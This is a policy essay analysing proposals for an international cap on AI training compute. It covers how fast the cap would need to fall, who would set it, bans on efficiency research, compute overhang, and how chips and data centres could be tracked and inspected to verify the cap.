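A government that wants to hold capability steady while training methods improve has to keep lowering its cap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed this in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (TIME, March 2023). He argued that the six-month pause proposed in FLI's recent open letter would achieve far too little, and asked for an indefinite, worldwide ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train a model. Governments would "move it downward over the coming years" to offset more efficient algorithms, and would make no exceptions for themselves or their militaries. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the ceiling or for how fast to lower it.

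Later in 2023, an open letter calling for an international AI treaty asked governments to agree on compute thresholds and a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improved, but left the details to negotiators. Under Miotti's draft treaty of the same year, a conference in Geneva would review the cap at least once a year. The draft lists better algorithms and new prompting techniques among the reasons that dangerous systems will need less compute over time.

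### How fast the cap would have to fall

Let T0 be the cap at the start, t the number of years since then, and g the yearly efficiency gain, which is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. To keep the best permitted model at the same level, the cap has to follow

T(t) = T0 × g^(−t)

A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by a factor of g each year reaches 10^22 FLOP after log 100 / log g years. If governments lower the cap d years late, a training run at the old cap can use g^d times as much compute as they intended. The table lists this factor as "slack".

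| Yearly efficiency gain | Years for the cap to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 | Slack after a 30-day delay | Slack after a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 9% | 3 times |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 21% | 10 times |
| 20-fold | 1.5 | 28% | 20 times |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 40% | 60 times |

MIRI used the threefold rate to choose its cap, and Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold. The two highest rates come from Scher's study of newer models.

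A month's delay is tolerable at any of these rates, because even the largest 30-day slack, 40%, is about the average gap between two standard estimates of the same run. A year's delay is much more serious. At the twentyfold rate, a developer could get as much from 10^24 FLOP at the end of the year as from 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly GPT-4's total, at the start.

An annual conference could allow for this by setting each new cap at the level needed by the end of the year. Instead of 10^24 FLOP, delegates would choose 3.3 × 10^23 at the threefold rate or 5 × 10^22 at the twentyfold rate. The cap would then be stricter than necessary for most of the year, and developers would probably complain.

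These delays include only the time to decide, but someone must also notice that efficiency has improved. If that takes six months, the slack is 1.7 times at the threefold rate and 4.5 times at the twentyfold rate, so slow measurement can do more harm than a month of deliberation. Epoch AI considers the existing evidence weak, which suggests that six months may be optimistic.

Governments could avoid repeated decisions by writing a falling schedule into the treaty, but they would have to guess g in advance. If they assumed a threefold yearly gain and the true rate was twentyfold, the cap would be 44 times too high after two years, and the opposite mistake would make it 44 times too low. MIRI considers too high a cap the worse error, which favors assuming a fast rate. But the cap would probably slow progress by stopping developers from training stronger models to learn from, so a schedule based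 on today's rate could turn out much too strict.

A falling cap would also restrict systems that nobody meant to restrict. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall below the 2 × 10^20 used to train AlphaFold, the protein-folding program, in 7.8 years if it fell threefold a year and in 2.8 years if it fell twentyfold a year. Training AlphaFold again would then need an exemption, unless its developers had learned to do it with less compute. MIRI's oversight threshold would have to fall too, or the cap would eventually drop to that level and leave no runs for inspectors to supervise.

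Lowering the cap can prolong a pause by some years, but a pause of several decades needs something else. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least 30 years. If efficiency tripled every year for that long, the cap would fall to about 5 × 10^9 FLOP, which a laptop can perform in a fraction of a second. Efficiency can't improve for that long, but the cap would become hard to enforce much earlier. After ten years it would be 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or half a day's work for one H100, and nobody could realistically inspect every computer capable of that.

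### Who moves the cap

The proposals give the job to different people, and most of them leave important parts of the procedure open.

| Proposal | How the cap falls | How the cap rises |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Countries review it at least once a year; an agency would take over later | The agency may lift it given compelling evidence that it can build advanced AI safely |
| July 2023 proposal for two thresholds | A neutral board of experts votes after a discovery | Automatically, by a slight amount every day |
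| Keep the Future Human | An international agency lowers it to compensate for better algorithms | The agency raises it if it judges this safe |
| Scher and colleagues | A director-general acts at once for 30 days, then the US and China must agree | The technical body proposes a change, which the US or China can veto |

MIRI's draft has the fastest procedure. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general of the treaty's technical body can immediately change the cap, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto.

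Suppose a researcher finds a method that cuts the compute needed to reach any capability to a fifth. The director-general lowers the cap from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP the same day. A month later, one of the two governments refuses to renew the change, perhaps because its companies had planned several training runs between the two limits. The cap goes back to 10^24 FLOP, which is now enough to train a model that would have taken 5 × 10^24 before the discovery.

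Many treaties require consensus for any change, which is reasonable when the existing rule keeps the same effect over time. But a fixed compute cap allows more capable models each time training methods improve. If either of the two governments can veto a lower cap at renewal, a deadlock leaves the old, higher one in place.

The draft could reverse the default, so that a lower cap stayed in force until both countries agreed to raise it. This would suit MIRI's cautious approach. But the director-general would become far more powerful, and a government that disliked a cut could not undo it alone. That might make both countries less willing to sign.

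Even under the existing rules, the director-general has reasons to hesitate before lowering the cap. The director-general serves a four-year term and needs the support of both governments for a second. A sudden cut could also be expensive for developers, because a country that discovers a run above the threshold has to halt it until the technical body approves it. A cut could therefore stop a run that inspectors had approved the week before.

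Under the July 2023 proposal, which weights operations by number format, a neutral board of experts would lower both the cap and the oversight threshold through a very rapid but formal vote. Neither government could veto the cuts. Anyone who wants an individual exception to train above the cap would have to convince a supermajority of the board and get the unanimous consent of the countries' representatives.

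The proposal's weakness is that it raises the cap by default. It gives no rate, but an increase of 0.19% a day would double the cap in a year. If efficiency also tripled, developers could do six times as much with a permitted run at the end of the year as at the beginning. The board could correct this, but it votes in response to discoveries. It would notice something like the transformer, but better data and many small improvements to training might never give it an obvious reason to vote.

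Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* is the most flexible. The agency can raise or lower the cap, and the figure takes legal force in the signatory countries. Aguirre suggests that raising the cap should require very strong evidence, roughly at the level of provable safety guarantees. But the example gives no voting rule or deadline for lowering it, so it is hard to tell how quickly the agency could act or whether one large country could block it. The agency also appears only in the plan's third stage, after the United States has paused large runs and set up domestic oversight.

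Any body that can raise the cap will face pressure to do so. The benefits of a higher cap go to a few companies that know what they would gain, while the added risk falls on everyone and is hard to see. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against US export controls on its chips, as Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). A demanding standard of proof like Aguirre's would give officials a reason to refuse, but none of the procedures protects them from governments that have lost interest in the pause.

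### Slowing efficiency instead

If training efficiency improved more slowly, the cap would not have to move so often. With efficiency improving 1.5-fold a year, the cap would take more than 11 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, and lowering it a year late would allow only 50% more effective compute than intended. The cap could then be adjusted at an annual conference. MIRI would therefore restrict research that makes training more efficient.

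Scher and colleagues give three reasons. Steady progress at threefold a year would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. Sudden jumps might come with little warning, whereas steady progress would at least give governments time to see the treaty becoming unstable. And an approach other than deep learning might need so little compute that the cap would not affect it.

The draft restricts four areas of research:

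- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of training across many scattered sites, or of evading the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would class each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, would remain unrestricted.

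The draft's list of approved techniques supports these restrictions, because a new method is illegal in any run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body adds it to the list. Inspectors therefore don't have to predict which inventions will matter. If they find an unfamiliar method in somebody's training code, they also have evidence of restricted research. The list does not cover small experiments, though, and Barnett's study shows that researchers have made many important discoveries with much less than 10^22 FLOP.

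PauseAI's suggestions are less developed. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It says governments should consider limiting the publication of algorithms that make training or running models more efficient, and limiting progress in chip design, chip manufacturing and new kinds of computing such as photonic chips.

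PauseAI says governments could enforce a publication ban with the same means they use against illegal pornography. The comparison is weak because police can usually recognize an illegal image but may not be able to tell an important improvement in training from other mathematics.

Limiting publication also slows progress less than limiting research, because a company could still make discoveries and use them in its own permitted runs. Its rivals would learn of them later, but so would the officials who decide when to lower the cap. The average rate of progress might fall while the most secretive company continued at its old pace.

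#### Scientific freedom

MIRI's plan would restrict AI research as well as compute. Scher and colleagues argue that AI improves through both more compute and better methods, so if only one were limited, progress could continue through the other. The most obvious objection is that governments should not decide what scientists may study. The paper accepts that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but Scher and colleagues hope a ban can be narrow enough to do little damage outside AI.

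They also point to precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech, and the question is still open. In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

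A less encouraging precedent they cite is the US arms-export rules, which held back private use of cryptography until 1996. Strong encryption is now in almost every phone. A government can slow the spread of useful mathematics for a while, but the pressure to release it grows with the number of businesses that want it, and far more businesses could use better AI training than a hydrogen bomb design.

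The boundary of the ban would also be hard to draw. A way to train a model that reads X-rays with less compute might work equally well for a general-purpose model, so someone doing permitted research could discover a restricted method by accident. For such cases, the draft requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing the discoveries. Researchers would then have to report some of their best ideas to the government and might never get to publish them.

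#### Feasibility

Scher and colleagues think the community of AI researchers is small enough to monitor. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. The treaty would provide for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with former Soviet weapons scientists.

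Most researchers want a legal job, so a ban would probably stop most open work at large companies, but it would be much less reliable against small groups. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. They say verifying the ban would be complex and need continual revision.

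A ban that slows progress without stopping it could still be useful. If it reduced the yearly efficiency gain from twentyfold to threefold, governments would have 4.2 years instead of 1.5 to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. The ban only has to slow progress enough for governments to lower the cap in time. The danger is a single large discovery made in secret, which governments could not foresee from a low average rate of progress.

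#### Authoritarian misuse

A government that tracks researchers and inspects data centres could use the same powers against its critics. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, since enforcement could create a strong control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest multilateral controls, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards against government abuse.

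The comparison works only for readers who expect someone to build a superintelligence soon. Those who doubt it would be accepting new surveillance powers to protect against something that may never happen. The safeguards are also much vaguer than the powers they are supposed to limit.

Some supporters of a pause answer that the world already controls nuclear, chemical and biological materials without becoming totalitarian. This is a good defence of inspecting data centres, which are also physical objects, but a weaker defence of research bans, because enforcing those means finding out what people are thinking about and whom they have told.

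### Compute overhang

A cap on training does not stop anyone from buying chips, and companies will want more of them to run the models they already have. The unused training capacity that builds up while the cap is in place is called compute overhang. If governments then lifted the cap, developers could use all of this capacity at once, and capabilities might jump.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants AI to advance quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He says that ending a long pause could release "explosive advances", because hardware and algorithms would have kept improving in the meantime. These advances would be riskier than steady progress, and society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. Bostrom does not estimate how likely this is.

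People who are more sympathetic to restraint share the concern. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks humanity should try hard to be able to restrain AI development, and he counts overhang among the drawbacks. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord warns that a moratorium could let compute accumulate and leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when it lifts. This crowding is a separate problem from the speed of the jump. A cap stops the leaders while everyone else catches up, so more competitors start the next race, and none of them has a lead large enough to let it slow down for safety.

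Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows fourfold a year during the pause and efficiency improves threefold a year. The effective training compute available to developers would then grow 12-fold each year, so the jump could be about 1,700-fold if the pause ended after three years. Lowering the cap does not reduce this figure, since it only keeps the permitted level constant while the possible level rises.

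#### The "dry tinder" argument

Davidson makes the argument in the most detail, but about a different kind of pause. In Plan A, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, the United States and China hold back AI software from about 2030 but keep building chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, presents it as a proposal, not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In the scenario, the stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

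Davidson worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they soon reach superintelligence. He compares the unused chips to dry tinder piled up in a city with a fire outside its gates. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

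Unused algorithms can also accumulate while a cap is in place. Under Plan A, companies publish their new methods and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could apply all the forbidden methods immediately. PauseAI's limits on publication would make this harder, and MIRI's research ban is meant to keep the methods from being developed at all.

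Davidson also explains why people disagree about how much overhang matters. Someone who is 99% sure that the next intelligence explosion will kill everyone would see little added danger in making it 100 times faster. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress slow, would see much more, because a pause that removes the shortage could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

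Extra chips can also weaken an agreement while it is still in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leading country's frozen level. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The leading country then has less time to respond and has to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the dates are only illustrative, but the direction of the effect is convincing.

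#### Raising the cap slowly

Governments could avoid a jump by raising the cap gradually. The July 2023 proposal raises it a little every day for this reason. At one doubling a year, a cap would take about 13 years to rise from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP, and at a tenfold increase a year it would take four. Officials could stop the increase if a new model worried them. They would also have to allow for efficiency, since a cap that doubles each year permits much faster growth in capability if training methods are improving.

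*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a second paper by the same author, gives another reason to think a jump is avoidable. It considers a laboratory that normally spends half its compute on making AI more capable. If the laboratory pauses for a year while its compute quadruples, it then needs only an eighth of its compute to advance at the pace it would have followed without the pause, which leaves the rest for safety research or customers. In Gan's model, the direct danger of an advance depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. Speed does harm by leaving less time to learn about safety, and a pause can provide some of that time beforehand. The model does not cover Bostrom's concern that people outside the laboratory also need time to adapt.

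MIRI's conditions for ending its halt would also slow AI development. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and the world has set up a closely monitored joint project to go above the cap first. This would prevent a race among everyone waiting below the cap, but it would also put the most advanced AI under a single project, the kind of centralization that worries Carlsmith.

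All these plans assume that governments still control the process when the cap rises. If the treaty collapses, the plans do nothing about an overhang, and the number of chips matters more than the schedule.

#### Limiting the chips

MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. Manufacturers could replace old chips and expand modestly, but nobody could stockpile enough for a quick breakout after leaving the treaty. Chips last only a few years, and if factories made only replacements, the total stock would stop growing. The bans on better chip designs and manufacturing methods would keep the replacements from being much faster. In the calculation above, the yearly factor would fall from 12 to 3, and a successful ban on algorithm research would reduce it further.

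People who use existing models would have to share a nearly fixed supply of computing power while demand for it grew, and prices would probably rise. Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling the chip industry. A country might then have to spend a decade or more rebuilding the industry before it could attempt a superintelligence. They decided that monitoring could provide enough protection while keeping the benefits of the chips.

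Plan A has a much looser limit. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, countries cap the growth of robot and compute production at fourfold a year, which still allows a thousandfold increase in five years. Kokotajlo's main answer to overhang is therefore to make the growth reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal breaks down, each side destroys the chips the other has built since the deal began. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. The rival could also hold kill switches.

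Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Taking even a few days to detect the violation or respond to it could be too long, because the intelligence explosion might already be over. The other side would also destroy the government's own data centres in return. China would have a particular reason to hold back, because under Plan A's figures it would have more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides lost everything they had built since the deal. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and much of their automated industry to prevent quick rebuilding.

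Davidson would rather reverse Plan A's priorities by banning new data centres and chip factories and then letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments could build more chips if they later changed their minds, but would find it very hard to destroy chips the economy had come to depend on. Davidson acknowledges two drawbacks. Software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that do not.

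This approach would bring back the efficiency problem for a compute cap. If software is the permitted way to make progress, the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling, and governments have to keep lowering the cap for everyone outside the approved projects. MIRI's proposal restricts both chips and research instead of choosing between them, which leaves the least overhang but requires more control than the alternatives.

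## Checking the cap through chips and data centres

Nobody can tell from a finished model how many operations went into training it, so inspectors have to watch the hardware to enforce a cap. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the fact that chips are physical and can be counted as a reason to monitor compute instead of data or algorithms. In practice, a cap on operations limits how many chips anyone may run unobserved, and for how long.

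### From operations to chips and days

The conversion takes one line:

operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed is a chip's top speed in FLOP/s, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve on average.

Scher and colleagues used this relation when they decided that groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents could go unmonitored. They assumed 8-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's top speed is about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilisation of one half. Sixteen chips then perform

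16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that rate, 16 chips take 7.3 days to reach MIRI's oversight threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach its cap of 10^24 FLOP, so a run above the cap would be impractically slow.

MIRI calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips running at the average speed of DeepSeek's chips during DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take almost six years to reach the cap.

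The table applies MIRI's assumptions to clusters of other sizes. The last column shows when governments should have registered all clusters of that size, counting from the day the treaty takes effect.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
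| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadline falls about when an unregistered cluster could finish its first training run at the cap. This schedule comes from an appendix. The draft treaty is stricter and gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit, which looks very ambitious for the smallest clusters.

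### Declaring, tracking and inspecting chips

MIRI's draft treaty would first require each country to register the location, type and number of the chips in every cluster above the limit, and to update the register at least every 90 days. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction.

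The next step is to consolidate the chips. Most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could keep their chips in place, under the same owners. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into shared, monitored facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors could then check the chips against the register and check how the owners use the chips. The draft lists cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. If these methods left too much doubt, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

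New chips would be monitored from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility. This is conceivable because so few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make those processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. For this reason, MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification recommends tracking chips rather than data centres.

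Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five US companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, so declarations from those five would cover most of it.

Outside these companies, the records are much less complete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which is also building its own chip supply chain.

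### Which task fails first

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide enforcement into three tasks. Governments have to stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. They conclude that finding undeclared chips is the first task to become impossible as a violation takes less compute, and that detection weakens sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts (MW) of power.

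The figure comes mainly from one test, in which Joshua Clymer used a program to classify satellite images. The program recognized every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The largest of those four was only 3.2 MW, so the test provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW.

Cooling requirements support this result. A 10 MW data centre needs large cooling equipment but usually occupies a building of only about 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings below roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel.

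Including smaller data centres also increases the number of sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW, but visiting every site above 0.1 MW would take a far larger organization.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure is weak, because one public study can show that detection works at that size but not that it fails at smaller sizes. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think even ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. Their study leaves out consumer graphics chips and all legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles.

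Recognizing a data centre in a picture is also different from finding one in a country. Epoch AI, which maps large data centres from public sources, says it may miss many sites below 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. This is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail. But Epoch AI lacks a government's powers and was looking only for the largest sites.

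Scher and colleagues at MIRI similarly consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce.

### A low cap allows small clusters to break it

The lower the cap, the fewer chips a violation takes. The next table uses MIRI's assumptions again.

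| Cap (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 28 hours | 130 |
| 10^25 | 12 days | 1,300 |
| 10^26 | 117 days | 13,000 |
| 10^27 | 3.2 years | 130,000 |

A developer who wanted to exceed a cap of roughly 10^26 FLOP within three months would need a data centre just large enough for satellites to spot. None of the main proposals sets its cap at that level. Exceeding Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take a data centre ten times larger. Exceeding MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would take one about a hundredth of the size at which satellite detection begins to weaken.

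MIRI set its cap this low as a precaution, but nobody can enforce it by looking for data centres. Governments would have to rely on records of who bought the chips and on people who know where the chips are.

Chip records alone could verify a cap only if they were almost complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary companies and universities with nothing to hide, but a million chips would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000. Governments would have to account for 99.95% of all chips to rule out even one such cluster from records alone, and all but about six in every million to rule out a cluster of 130 chips.

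Governments can demand sales records that Epoch AI never sees, so they should get much closer to a full count. They probably won't get close enough, and human sources would have to fill the gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and international search warrants. One model is the US securities regulator's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, though none has ever done so.

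Human sources are also less likely to reveal small projects. A site with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, while a site with 130 chips needs very few people. However, few researchers have the necessary skills, so intelligence agencies might notice if some of them disappeared into a secret project.

MIRI set its cap below the level it considers dangerous, so a missed violation need not be a disaster. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. If danger begins only at 10^26, the low cap gives inspectors those three years to find the cluster. However, nobody knows where the danger begins, and better training methods would shorten the time available.

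### Cheaper chips and better methods

Both main trends in AI make detection harder. The first is that chips do more work for the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 MW for its computers. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which would raise the site's computing power per megawatt from about 840 to 2,300 H100-equivalents.

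Satellites can detect a data centre's heat and cooling equipment, but they can't measure its FLOP/s. If the detection limit stays at 10 MW, a data centre just below it could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents at the 2028 density, enough to reach MIRI's cap in about 12 hours.

Chips are also getting cheaper. MIRI set its limit at 16 H100-equivalents partly because very few individuals own that many. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $68,000 in 2030. Many more people and small firms would then exceed the limit in their ordinary work, and inspectors would have to deal with all of them. MIRI's proposed ban on better chip designs would slow this trend, but it would not affect chips that people already own.

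The second trend is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, which is why several proposals would lower the cap over time. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of cluster needing monitoring falls at the same rate. At their rate of threefold a year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop below two after two years and reach a single chip after two and a half. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, it would have to reach a single chip in about 14 months. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, so MIRI's limit has very little room to fall. This is another reason MIRI's plan depends on its research ban.

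### Are the other two tasks easier?

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could still keep monitored chips compliant under a much lower cap, though enforcement would cost more. Inspectors would watch each chip individually, so it would not matter how few chips a violation takes. As a last resort, someone could cut the power to the whole facility.

That argument requires continuous monitoring, which matters more the lower the cap is. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run at 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours, using about 0.4% of its monthly capacity. An inspector who came once a month could easily miss it, and even a permanent inspector would have to distinguish it from permitted work. A run at 10^27 FLOP would occupy the whole site for almost four months.

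*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide constant monitoring. For constant monitoring, governments need trustworthy equipment inside the data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into the chips would take another two to five years to develop.

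Much of this technology is still at the design stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives a first outline of a monitoring system for rivals, and invites critics to look for flaws in the design before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Friedman's critique of the Plan A scenario, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the scenario's own assessment describes core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule.

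Switching everything off would work in the meantime, but a long shutdown would break the promise in MIRI's treaty that people can go on using existing models. It would also affect mostly American companies, since they own most of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are right that this task has a reliable fallback, but a government might leave the treaty rather than agree to a shutdown.

The case for tracking new chips is stronger. Only a handful of factories can make advanced AI chips, and governments could stop production at any factory they could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories infeasible for now. Such factories might become possible if simpler chips became dangerous, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters they supplied. But a low cap makes losing even a few chips more serious. Under MIRI's assumptions, one missing shipment of 130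 chips would be enough for a forbidden training run within three months.

Governments can also begin this work without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using US export controls to test ways of checking where chips are. It classes on-site inspection as an established method and remote location checks as a new one. The remote checks measure how long a chip takes to respond to nearby servers.

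If governments succeed in tracking new chips, they only have to search for undeclared ones once, when the treaty begins. The hidden stock could not grow afterwards, and it would shrink as chips wore out, but better training methods could make it more dangerous. If a secret cluster lost a fifth of its chips each year while training efficiency tripled, its effective computing power would grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. Tracking would therefore make the search much easier, but a low cap would still need either a very thorough first search or slower progress in training methods.

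How thoroughly inspectors must search depends partly on politics. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" but expects inspections to cause trouble, because the same chips may serve commercial, intelligence and military projects. An inspector who can confirm that a run stayed below the cap may also learn how quickly a country could mobilize its computers. If a government limits access to protect its secrets, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access.

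Daley cites the 1963 negotiations over nuclear tests as a precedent. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests and banned only those that each side could detect from a distance. Negotiators could do the same with compute by setting the cap near 10^26 FLOP, because breaking a cap that high quickly would require a data centre that satellites can see. That cap would be a hundred times higher than the one MIRI considers prudent.
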